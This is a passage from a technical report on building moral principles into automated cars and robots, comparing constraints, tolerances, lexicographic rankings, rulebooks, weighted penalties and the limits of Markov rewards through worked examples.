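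Requiring forbidden states to have zero probability is workable here only because those states are speeds, which the car controls. The model doesn't include collisions. If every road carried a tiny probability of collision and the designer forbade collisions, the only permitted policy would be to stay at home. Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable if no policy satisfies its principle, and they advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications.

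Duties with a tolerance reintroduce exchange rates, because the constraint adds up their penalties, which must therefore be comparable. Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 also reduces the loss of task value in the first task by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 1.4 points per unit of penalty. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it while exceeding it on some runs. A tolerance of one expected violation permits a car that commits two violations half the time and none otherwise. In the simulation with a tolerance of 9, the car speeds with some probability on the first road in light pedestrian traffic.

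Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to build the same moral requirements into the car in two ways, by changing the reward and by defining duties with a tolerance, which act as a constraint. The car could never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, and it could speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once on average. With the constraint, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements. With the reward, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. The experts also finished faster with the constraint, in 24 minutes on average against 45. Seven people is a very small sample, and the task favoured the constraint, because "at most once on average" is already a limit on an expected total. To get the same result from a reward, the experts had to find a penalty that produced one violation on average,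 which means guessing the constraint's Lagrange multiplier by trial and error.

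## Ranking principles in strict order

Choosing the size of a penalty for breaking a constraint means choosing an exchange rate. A designer can try to avoid this by ranking the principles and giving each one absolute priority over those below it, as Asimov did with his laws. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

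### One criterion at a time

Lexicographic optimisation starts with a list of criteria c₁, c₂, …, c_N, from most to least important, each of which the controller should make as small as possible. It then works down the list:

1. Minimise c₁ over all plans that the machine can carry out, and call the lowest value c₁*.
2. Minimise c₂ over the plans with c₁ = c₁*, and call the lowest value c₂*.
3. Minimise c₃ over the plans with c₁ = c₁* and c₂ = c₂*, and continue in the same way to the end.

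In the earlier braking problem, a car could brake in a straight line and hit a pedestrian at 5.7 m/s, or cross the centre line by 1.5 m and, let us suppose, miss them. If the designer ranks impact speed first, distance over the line second and comfort third, step 1 rules out braking in a straight line, because swerving reduces the impact speed to zero. Step 2 keeps only the swerves that cross the line by no more than 1.5 m, and step 3 picks the smoothest of them. The designer never has to say how many metres over the line are as bad as 1 m/s of impact. But if the designer swaps the first two criteria, the car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian, so the designer still makes a moral decision, now by choosing the order instead of the penalties.

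The procedure needs a separate optimisation for every criterion. A controller that has three levels of rules and a final performance objective, and that replans ten times a second, has to solve 40 problems a second. Each level also adds constraints to the next.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) nevertheless built lexicographic optimisation into a model predictive controller for ethical decisions in automated driving. According to *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), their framework ranks road users by priority and reduces collision risk in descending order of that ranking. If pedestrians rank above cyclists, a strict version of the procedure first minimises the risk to pedestrians, and uses the risk to cyclists only to choose among plans that tie.

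### Rulebooks

A complete ranking requires the designer to order every pair of principles, including pairs on which nobody has a settled view. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a looser structure, the rulebook, for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. A rulebook gives rules priorities, but the designer may leave some rules unranked relative to each other.

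Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises as the violation gets more serious. How the score is defined matters most when the car has to break the rule. If any violation of a 45 km/h speed limit scores 1, slowing from 100 to 50 does not improve the car's score. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Their method never treats a situation as infeasible, so the controller can always look for the least bad outcome.

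Under the rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. A score of 1 means a violation:

| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
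| a: carry on towards the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: pass outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: pass outside the lane by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Avoiding blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, and neither outranks the other. Trajectories b, c and d all rank above a, because only a is blocked. Trajectory c ranks above d because it is shorter and they are otherwise the same. But b and c can't be compared, because b violates clearance and c violates lane keeping. They aren't tied either, because in a rulebook two outcomes are equivalent only if every rule gives them the same score.

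The car still has to follow one trajectory, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary.

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations, based on public discourse, set the priorities. They regard the gaps as freedom to choose details that don't matter to whoever writes the specification. That description doesn't fit this gap if the obstacle is a person changing a tyre, because the choice between b and c then determines how close the car comes to them.

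Developers can also add a new rule below all the others, or merge rules of equal rank into one. Neither step reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contains. But the merged rule can be a weighted sum, which reintroduces exchange rates between rules of the same rank, even though none exist between ranks.

Another of their examples ranks collisions by fault. A car can't stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. This may be sensible here, but a car that followed the ranking literally would also avoid scraping a parked car even if that meant a severe crash with a vehicle that had run a red light.

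### Why a strict ranking has no formula

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when two criteria can each take any real value, no objective function at all can reproduce their lexicographic order. The result covers every formula that turns the two criteria into one real number, however complicated or discontinuous, as well as weighted sums. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof, which goes like this when lower numbers are better:

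1. Suppose that such a function J(x, y) exists, where x is the first criterion and y the second, and the better-ranked plan always has the lower J.
2. Take any value a of the first criterion and compare the plans (a, 1) and (a, 2). They tie on the first criterion, so the second decides, and J(a, 1) < J(a, 2). These two numbers are the ends of an interval that belongs to a.
3. Take any larger value b. The plan (a, 2) ranks above (b, 1), because the first criterion decides, so J(a, 2) < J(b, 1). The interval belonging to b therefore lies entirely above the interval belonging to a.
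4. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one for each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, every value of the first criterion gets a different fraction.
5. Fractions can be put in an endless numbered list, but the real numbers can't. There are too few fractions to go round, so J does not exist.

The proof uses only two values of the second criterion, so the difficulty comes entirely from the first. If the values of the first criterion can be put in a numbered list, a suitable J exists. A digital computer can store only finitely many different numbers, so an engineer can encode a ranking in software. The encoding depends on how finely the software divides the first criterion.

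### When a weight is enough

Suppose that any two different values of the first criterion are at least δ apart, and that the second criterion stays within a range of width R. The weighted sum

J = w·c₁ + c₂

then reproduces the ranking for any w > R/δ. A plan that is better on c₁ saves at least w·δ, which is more than R, and it can lose at most R on c₂. When two plans tie on c₁, c₂ decides.

If c₁ is a collision probability calculated in steps of 10⁻⁹ and c₂ is a delay of up to 600 seconds, the weight on c₁ must exceed 600/10⁻⁹, or 6 × 10¹¹. One certain collision then counts as much as 19,000 years of delay. Adding more levels raises the weight further. If comfort ranks third, with a range of 100 points, and delay is measured in steps of one second, delay needs a weight above 100 and collision probability needs one of about 6 × 10¹³. Weights this large bring back the erratic steering that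 Gerdes and Thornton warned about.

Coarser steps keep the weights small. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, divide the violations of each rule into a few numbered intervals. In their running example, a vehicle has broken down in the car's lane, and the planner ranks avoiding collisions above making progress and progress above staying in the lane. Collisions score 0 or 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and lane violations 0 to 3. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly:

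| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The worst lane violation adds 3, less than one step of progress, and the worst progress and lane scores together add 27, less than one collision. Because the weights are powers of two, each rule has its own block of binary digits in the total.

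This example has only one level of collision, so if every available plan leads to a collision, they all score 1 and the planner chooses by progress. A fast crash can then rank above a slow one. More collision levels would fix this. Halder and colleagues also recommend that a separate check approve such manoeuvres, with a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve.

### Certificates for the weights

The bound R/δ works for any collection of plans, but much smaller weights are enough for some problems. A weighted objective can violate the ranking when two plans have almost the same collision risk but very different delays. If the trade-off between risk and delay is gradual enough, no such pair exists near the best plan.

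Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out exactly which weights are sufficient for a large class of problems. Their controller has L levels of rules, with total violations V₁ to V_L, and below them a performance cost J, such as deviation from the desired speed. The question is when minimising J + w₁V₁ + … + w_L·V_L gives the same plan as the step-by-step procedure. Their theorem has three conditions:

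- Existence: the set of possible trajectories is compact (closed and bounded), and every minimisation has a solution.
- Uniqueness: there is exactly one lexicographic optimum.
- Convexity: a blend of any two possible trajectories is also possible, and the constraint functions and J are convex, so that the value for a blend never exceeds the same blend of the two separate values.

Each trajectory corresponds to a point with coordinates V₁, …, V_L and J. The theorem concerns the set of these points, together with every point that is worse than one of them in some coordinate and better in none. The lexicographic optimum minimises the weighted sum if and only if the weights, with a 1 for J, define a flat surface that touches this set at the optimum and has the rest of the set on one side. If this condition holds and the weighted sum has only one minimiser, the two methods give the same plan.

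One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The controller chooses z₁ and z₂ between 0 and 10. The top rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8, the second rule is z₁ ≤ 3, and J = −2z₁ − z₂. The step-by-step procedure gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 5. With penalties proportional to the violations, a weighted sum could depart from this plan in three ways:

- Raising z₂ by 1 improves J by 1 and adds a penalty of w₁.
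- Raising z₁ by 1 and lowering z₂ by 1 improves J by 1 and adds a penalty of w₂.
- Raising z₁ alone by 1 improves J by 2 and adds a penalty of w₁ + w₂.

None of these improves the objective if both weights are above 1. Equal weights of 2 therefore enforce the strict ranking, and w₁ doesn't need to be far larger than w₂. But if the penalties are squared, no finite weights reproduce this plan, for the same reason that a single quadratic penalty was inexact.

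Engineers commonly separate the levels by large factors anyway. Hajieghrary and colleagues at the automated-driving company Torc Robotics examined this habit in the nuPlan driving simulator, with levels for safety, law and comfort weighted 100:10:1. They could calculate suitable weights for eleven types of scenario, and in nine of these the ratios were 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. The three cases of 1:1:1 are weak evidence, because their weights lie in the middle of the permitted range of 1 to 10⁸, where the method puts them when almost any weights will do. Two types of scenario are more telling, because they required a weight of at least about 89 on comfort. The usual weight was 10, so the performance cost could override comfort rules that ranked above it.

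The calculated weights also go out of date quickly, because the right values depend on which rules are restricting the car at that moment. Weights calculated at one moment were still valid at another moment of the same episode in 85 of 219 comparisons. In an episode recorded every tenth of a second, the weights typically failed at the next step, and none remained valid for more than 0.3 seconds. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest monitoring the weighted sum and returning to the full procedure when the weights fail, but their monitor detected only 55 per cent of the failures. The motion of a car isn't convex either, so the controller has to replace it with a linear approximation at each step for the theorem to apply.

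### Changing the weights during the search

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, take another route and let the weights change while the optimiser is working. They minimise

F(x, k) = Σ g_i(k)·r_i(x)

where r_i(x) is the violation of rule i by plan x. As k grows, the weight g_i of each rule shrinks towards zero relative to the weight of the rule above it. For any two plans, the sum gives the right order once k is large enough. If the plans differ by 0.001 on the first rule and by 1 in the other direction on the second, the first weight has to be more than 1,000 times the second. If they differ by only 0.000001 on the first rule, it has to be more than a million times larger. In general, no finite k is large enough for every pair, as Debreu's result would lead one to expect.

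Their algorithm takes small steps that reduce F and gradually raises k. They prove that it approaches points where no small change improves the top rule to first order. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is convex and compact, that the rules are smooth, that the relative weights eventually only shrink, and that each round makes enough progress. These points may not be the lexicographic optimum. In a test problem with two variables, the algorithm reached the optimum from 2.5 per cent of 10,000 starting points when the lower rule's weight shrank quickly, and from all of them when it shrank slowly.

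Keeping the lower-ranked rules in the sum can help the search find a better plan in traffic. In one simulation, a vehicle cut in ahead of the car and braked to join a queue. The car could wait or move into the free lane on the left, and its rules ranked arriving on time above lane keeping. The step-by-step procedure waited in all 15 variants, apparently stuck in a plan that small changes couldn't improve. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 variants and produced the better-ranked result in 13.

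That count treated differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties. Across the variants, the average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was higher with the new method, at 0.0038 against 0.00006. A few bad variants could explain the higher average, but a strict comparison of the two averages would favour the car that waited.

### Minute differences in risk

Strict ranking works best for rules that a car can satisfy completely. Many plans keep the car on its own side of the line, so they tie at zero violation and the next rule decides. But collision risk is never exactly zero, and two plans hardly ever have the same risk, so the rules ranked below it hardly ever affect the choice.

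Suppose plan A has a collision probability of 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ and a delay of ten minutes, while plan B has a probability of 1.0000 × 10⁻⁶ and a delay of one second. If collision risk ranks first, the car chooses plan A. It accepts 599 more seconds of delay to reduce the probability of a collision by one in ten billion, a rate of about 190,000 years of delay per collision avoided. Under strict ranking, the car would accept any higher rate too, so the designer, who wanted to avoid setting an exchange rate between safety and time, has in effect set an infinite one.

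No estimate of collision probability is accurate to one part in ten thousand, so sensor noise and model errors will often decide which plan ranks first. The second principle then almost never affects the choice, and the third affects it even less often. Halder and colleagues give an example in which a plan that scores 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second ranks above one that scores 3.006 and 2, where lower scores are better.

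The effect is worse when the lower-ranked criterion protects people. If pedestrian safety ranks above cyclist safety, a strictly lexicographic controller would double a cyclist's risk to reduce a pedestrian's risk by one part in a million.

Almost everyone who travels accepts some risk to save time, and few people would want a car that literally applied a strict ranking of safety over travel time, though a defender of the ranking could argue that a life is worth any amount of delay.

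### Tolerances, intervals and thresholds

A tolerance ε loosens the procedure. After finding the lowest possible risk c₁*, the controller keeps every plan with a risk of up to c₁* + ε and picks the one with the shortest delay. With ε = 10⁻⁸, it chooses plan B, as most people would.

A tolerance can make the choice between two plans depend on a third, as with these invented routes:

| Route | Collision probability | Delay |
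|---|---|---|
| Back road | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ | 600 s |
| Main road | 1.008 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 s |
| Motorway | 1.016 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 s |

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and all three routes open, the limit on risk is 1.010 × 10⁻⁶, and the car takes the main road. If the back road closes, the lowest available risk rises to 1.008 × 10⁻⁶ and the limit to 1.018 × 10⁻⁶, so the car takes the motorway. Closing a road the car wasn't going to use has made it take a riskier one. Comparing the routes in pairs doesn't help, because the main road beats the back road, the motorway beats the main road, and the back road beats the motorway.

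Fixed intervals like those of Halder and colleagues avoid the cycle because the controller sorts every plan into an interval before comparing any of them. In their example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically the same, but exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. The drawback is that a boundary can separate nearly equal risks. With boundaries at every multiple of 10⁻⁸, risks of 1.0099 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.0101 × 10⁻⁶ fall into different intervals, and the car accepts any delay to get the lower one. Risks of 1.0001 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.0099 × 10⁻⁶ count as equal, although the difference between them is 49 times as large as in the first pair.

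Intervals can also reverse the original ranking. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, the trajectory with the most progress ranks below one with slightly less, because both fall into the same interval for progress and are then ranked by the lane rule. Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 random test problems that finer intervals brought the results closer to those of strict ranking. But very fine intervals also restore the sensitivity to tiny differences that the intervals were meant to remove. To choose the right width, the designer has to judge how large a difference in risk matters, which can't be determined by the optimisation.

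With a threshold, the controller accepts any risk up to a set level, say one in a million per trip, and minimises only the excess. Plans A and B both pass, so the controller chooses plan B because it has the shorter delay. Unlike a tolerance, a fixed threshold doesn't shift when a road closes. But the controller ignores differences in risk below the threshold, so it would accept a risk of one in a million instead of one in a billion to save one second. The designer can correct this by adding the remaining risk to the delay with a weight, which brings back an exchange rate, but only for risks below the threshold.

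I think this last arrangement is more defensible than a strict ranking of risks, even though the threshold is arbitrary. A risk of 1.1 in a million is hardly different morally from one in a million, but legislatures also set speed limits even though 51 km/h is hardly different from 50. However, legislatures set those limits in public, while usually only the engineers who chose a planner's tolerance or interval width know its value.

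## Principles that no single reward can express

The basic Markov decision process represents objectives only through a reward, so a planner that uses it cannot specify a ranking of principles or a threshold separately. Any principle has to be written as a sum of numbers, each of which depends on a single step.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. This is trivially true for some principles. If a rule names exactly one action for each state, the designer can pay +1 for that action and −1 for every other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out. The difficulties start when a principle permits several ways of behaving, compares how people fare, or depends on what happened earlier.

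### Four axioms for gambles and a fifth for time

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences between gambles fit the maximisation of an expected number, which they called utility. The preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
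- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome C doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Two approaches from earlier in the report violate these axioms. A rulebook that leaves lane keeping and clearance unranked violates completeness. A strict ranking of safety above punctuality violates continuity, because no gamble between a punctual safe trip and a fatal crash is exactly as good as a late but safe trip. The late trip is better if the gamble carries any chance of a crash, however small, and worse if it carries none. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that anyone who writes goals as a reward gives up incomparable and incommensurable goals.

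The four axioms assign a utility to a whole history, which is still not a reward for each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the missing condition and called it temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue after it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

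A step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but can't enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ reproduce them through u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

Promises violate the fifth axiom. Suppose that bringing a neighbour her medicine is worth 1 more than not bringing it, and 6 more once the robot has promised to. The promise multiplies the difference by 6, but the axiom allows a factor of at most 1. Without the fifth axiom, a reward can still work if it depends on the whole history, because the designer can set the reward at each step equal to the rise in utility from that step. But as Bowling and colleagues warn, this requires a complete memory, and a controller with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

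### Equal treatment of two people

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three things a designer might want: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. For each, they found cases that no Markov reward can express. Reversing one of their examples gives a duty of equal treatment.

A clinic robot alternates between two patients, Ana and Ben, and can give either of them a quick visit (Q) or a long one (L). Its duty is to treat them alike. The policies QQ and LL fulfil the duty, while QL and LQ breach it. The designer wants a reward that makes QQ and LL the only optimal policies.

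1. Suppose QQ is optimal. The robot meets both patients, so a quick visit must be a best action with Ana and a best action with Ben. Otherwise the robot could raise its total by switching.
2. Suppose LL is optimal as well. By the same reasoning, a long visit is a best action with each patient.
3. Both actions are therefore best with Ana, and both are best with Ben.
4. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal. QL and LQ do so, which makes them optimal too.

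The proof works for any discount factor below 1 and whatever effects the visits have, provided the robot meets both patients under either uniform policy. Letting the uniform policies fall slightly short of the optimum doesn't help in this example either. Since the patients alternate whatever the robot does, the value of each policy is a part for Ana plus a part for Ben. It follows that V(QQ) + V(LL) = V(QL) + V(LQ), so the two uniform policies can't both have higher values than both of the unequal ones.

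A designer who settles on quick visits for everyone can easily write a reward for that. But no reward on these two states can express the comparative duty, which requires the robot to treat both patients the same while leaving it free to discover whether quick or long visits work better.

The designer can avoid the problem identified in the proof by adding the previous patient's treatment to the state and penalising any difference between it and the current patient's treatment. Another option is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the clinic, a score could give +1 for a quick visit to Ana and −1 for a quick visit to Ben. Ignoring discounting, each uniform policy totals zero over a round of visits, QL totals +1 and LQ totals −1. The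 designer then adds the constraint that the total must be zero.

Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested each set with a linear program that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. But random sets of policies aren't moral principles, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real duty would fail the test.

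### The fair lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case in which people care about chance itself. Say a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims. Giving it to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, yet many people think that tossing a coin is better than either, because it gives both patients a chance. Expected utility can't agree:

u(toss) = ½·u(Ana) + ½·u(Ben) ≤ the larger of u(Ana) and u(Ben)

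Suppose a kidney can go to Ana or Ben, who are equally good recipients, and someone prefers tossing a coin to choosing either outright. Expected reward cannot express this preference, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two outcomes and cannot exceed both. All three options tie, so a controller that maximises expected reward might toss the coin, but it would be just as likely to give the kidney to whoever comes first in a list. The preference for tossing breaks independence, the principle that replacing one recipient with an equally good one inside the gamble changes nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the matching result for policies, that no Markov reward makes a random mixture the only optimum.

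Defenders of expected utility reply that the case describes the outcomes incompletely. "Ben gets the kidney after a fair toss" differs from "Ben gets the kidney because the controller picked him", and the designer may value the two differently. In practice, the designer has to record the toss in the state and add a bonus to the reward for it. The bonus must be specified exactly, because a controller that receives it for every toss will keep tossing the coin.

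The economist Mark Machina showed in 1989 why the record has to last. A mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child directly. After her daughter wins the toss, her son argues that, by her own preferences, she should toss again rather than give the treat to his sister. The mother can answer that he has already had his chance, but that answer depends on the earlier toss.

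*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asks whether objectives that break the axioms are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. In Diamond's case, a third answer seems best, that "who gets the kidney" leaves out too much of what happened. The axioms hold with a fuller description, but the designer then has to decide what a fair procedure is and how much weight to give it before the controller can take it into account.

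### Several goals, risk and lost options

Skalse and Abate's main results use a demanding test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the order the designer intends. They argue that the whole ranking matters, not just the optimum, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate prove that when a designer has several goals, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's order of policies only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards can. This excludes strict rankings of the goals, maximin rules, and rules that maximise one reward provided another reaches a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. For example, three policies might give Ana and Ben totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Maximin puts (4, 4) first. For a weighted sum with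 positive weights w₁ and w₂ to do the same, 4w₁ + 4w₂ would have to exceed both 10w₁ and 10w₂. Adding the two conditions gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible.

The result is compatible with the weights of 32, 4 and 1 that Halder and colleagues used to reproduce a strict ranking, because their scores came in whole steps. Skalse and Abate include policies that randomise, and these can differ by arbitrarily small amounts on the top goal.

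A similar theorem applies to risk. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by maximising a concave function of the total, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate show that no second Markov reward can do this for all conceivable histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5, because two rewards that rank every history alike must have totals that differ only by a change of scale and starting point.

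This is because the right choice depends on the running total. Ignoring discounting, a controller that has earned nothing so far compares √5 = 2.24 with ½·√11 = 1.66 and plays safe. If it has already earned 100, it compares √105 = 10.247 with ½·√111 + ½·√100 = 10.268 and gambles. The state and the options are the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on these has the same values in both. The sum of rewards has the same defect for a designer who thinks ten injuries in one disaster are worse than ten spread over ten years.

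Skalse and Abate call their last class of tasks modal, because these tasks concern what could happen. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A robot may obey this without ever returning, or may break it along the way and still happen to return. Several moral ideas are also modal. Consent requires that the patient could have refused, and the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. The generalisation test that Hooker and Kim propose for machines in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* is modal too. An act passes only if its reasons would still hold, and the act would still be possible, if everyone with those reasons did the same. Stealing a watch from an open display fails because the shop would then lock its displays.

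In any single environment, an ordinary reward can match a modal task. For example, a designer who wants a warehouse robot to keep an escape route open can list every position from which the exit is reachable and penalise the others, but moving a shelf can make the list wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward matches a modal task in every environment, unless the task didn't depend on the environment.

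The limit applies to a single Markov reward, not to reinforcement learning as a whole, since special learning algorithms already exist for some tasks of all three kinds. The test is also stricter than some designers need. A designer who is confident that training will end close to the optimum cares mainly about which policies rank highest, and the +1 and −1 scheme can rank any deterministic policy that needs no memory highest.

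### Promises, and duties that follow a breach

Suppose a delivery robot is standing outside a neighbour's house at noon without her medicine. Whether it has wronged her depends on whether it promised to bring the medicine, which can't be determined from its position, the time and its cargo. The usual remedy is to add a marker to the state for an outstanding promise and to penalise the robot if the deadline passes while the marker is on.

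Linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of the signal temporal logic that Wu and Lyu used, does this systematically. Its operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually", so G(promise → F deliver) means that a delivery must follow every promise. Software turns the formula into an automaton that reads events one by one and stores only the information needed to check the rule. This automaton needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "delivery owed". Pairing them with the robot's physical states makes the problem Markov again.

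Each marker doubles the number of states. With 20 independent promises, each physical state has 2²⁰ (about a million) versions, and the controller has to plan or learn for all of them. The designer must also know in advance which facts about the past will matter. Penalising broken promises encourages the robot never to make any, while rewarding kept ones encourages it to make easy ones.

Some duties arise only because somebody has failed in another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how badly logic can cope with them:

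1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

In standard deontic logic, the logic of "ought", statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell them, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to, even though the statements seem consistent.

A cost function avoids this problem because it can score some failures as worse than others. Suppose going and telling scores 0, going without telling −1, staying at home without telling −5, and staying at home after telling −8. If Jones stays at home, not telling them is better. If he has to decide whether to phone before he knows whether he will go, telling them is better only if the probability that he goes is above 75 per cent.

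The scores do change what kind of failure staying at home is, because they treat the breach of a duty as a loss that a large enough gain can outweigh. If Jones could earn 6 by working that evening, an optimiser would have him stay at home and say nothing, for a net gain of 1. A hard constraint would preserve the duty, but, as in the braking problem, once all the remaining plans break it, it gives no way to choose between them.

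A duty to repair harm also requires the controller to remember the harm. A car that has scraped a parked car and driven on may have the same position and speed as one that hasn't, so the state must also record whether the car has scraped another without leaving a note. If the reward for leaving a note is larger than the penalty for the scrape, the car scores highest by scraping cars and leaving notes.

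### A cleaning robot with four norms

The blog post *AI Ethics*, by Daniel Kasenberg, points out that a law can conflict with itself, as when one person orders a robot to keep a door closed and another orders it to open the same door. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, built a controller to handle conflicts between norms. They wrote each norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), turned it into an automaton and combined all the automata with a Markov decision process. If the norms can't all hold, every policy has zero probability of obeying them all, so that probability can't be used to rank the policies. They therefore let the robot suspend any norm for a step. The norm's automaton then stays in the same state, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

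They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms that it shares with a person:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people who are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97. When it finds broken glass and cannot warn the person, ignoring the glass for even one step would cost at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, because the person has a 12.5 per cent chance of changing rooms at each step. Vacuuming the glass costs 200, so the robot does that, damaging itself to protect the person.

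In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Interrupting carries an average penalty of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever carries a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming up the glass, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up. This choice depends on the discount factor, which is 0.99. At 0.995, the penalties would be 3.98 for the warning and 200 for leaving the glass, so vacuuming it up would have the lower total. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

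The same design could handle Chisholm's kind of duty, with "if you cause damage, report it" as a separate norm. After breaking the norm against damage, the robot would still have a duty to report it. But it could suspend the reporting norm during the step when the damage occurs, so that the automaton never registers the damage. The robot would therefore report only if reporting reduced its reward by less than the norm's weight.

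Temporal logic thus gives the controller a memory, but the weights again let it trade one norm off against another. The method also needs a complete model of the environment, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms allow 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and 20 norms allow more than a million.

### Can every moral theory maximise something?

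Enlarging the state until a reward fits has a counterpart in philosophy called consequentialising. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore argue that, for any plausible moral theory, outcomes can be ranked so that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes. To do this, they count the act itself as part of the outcome and let the ranking differ from person to person. For example, if I may not break a promise even to stop five other people from breaking theirs, my ranking puts "I break one promise" below "five others break theirs".

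Campbell Brown replied in 2011 by proving that some theories can't be treated this way. He defined consequentialism strictly, with one ranking of possible worlds for everybody, and split the definition into three conditions. The first, agent neutrality, requires the same verdict whoever is choosing. The second rules out moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. The third, which he calls dominance, concerns how verdicts on different sets of options relate to each other. A theory that violates any of these conditions isn't consequentialist in his sense.

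Much of the dispute is about whether the ranking of outcomes must be agent-neutral, meaning the same for everyone. If each parent should save their own child first, each parent needs a different ranking, which Dreier and Portmore allow but Brown doesn't. Engineers can side with Dreier and Portmore because every controller already has its own objective.

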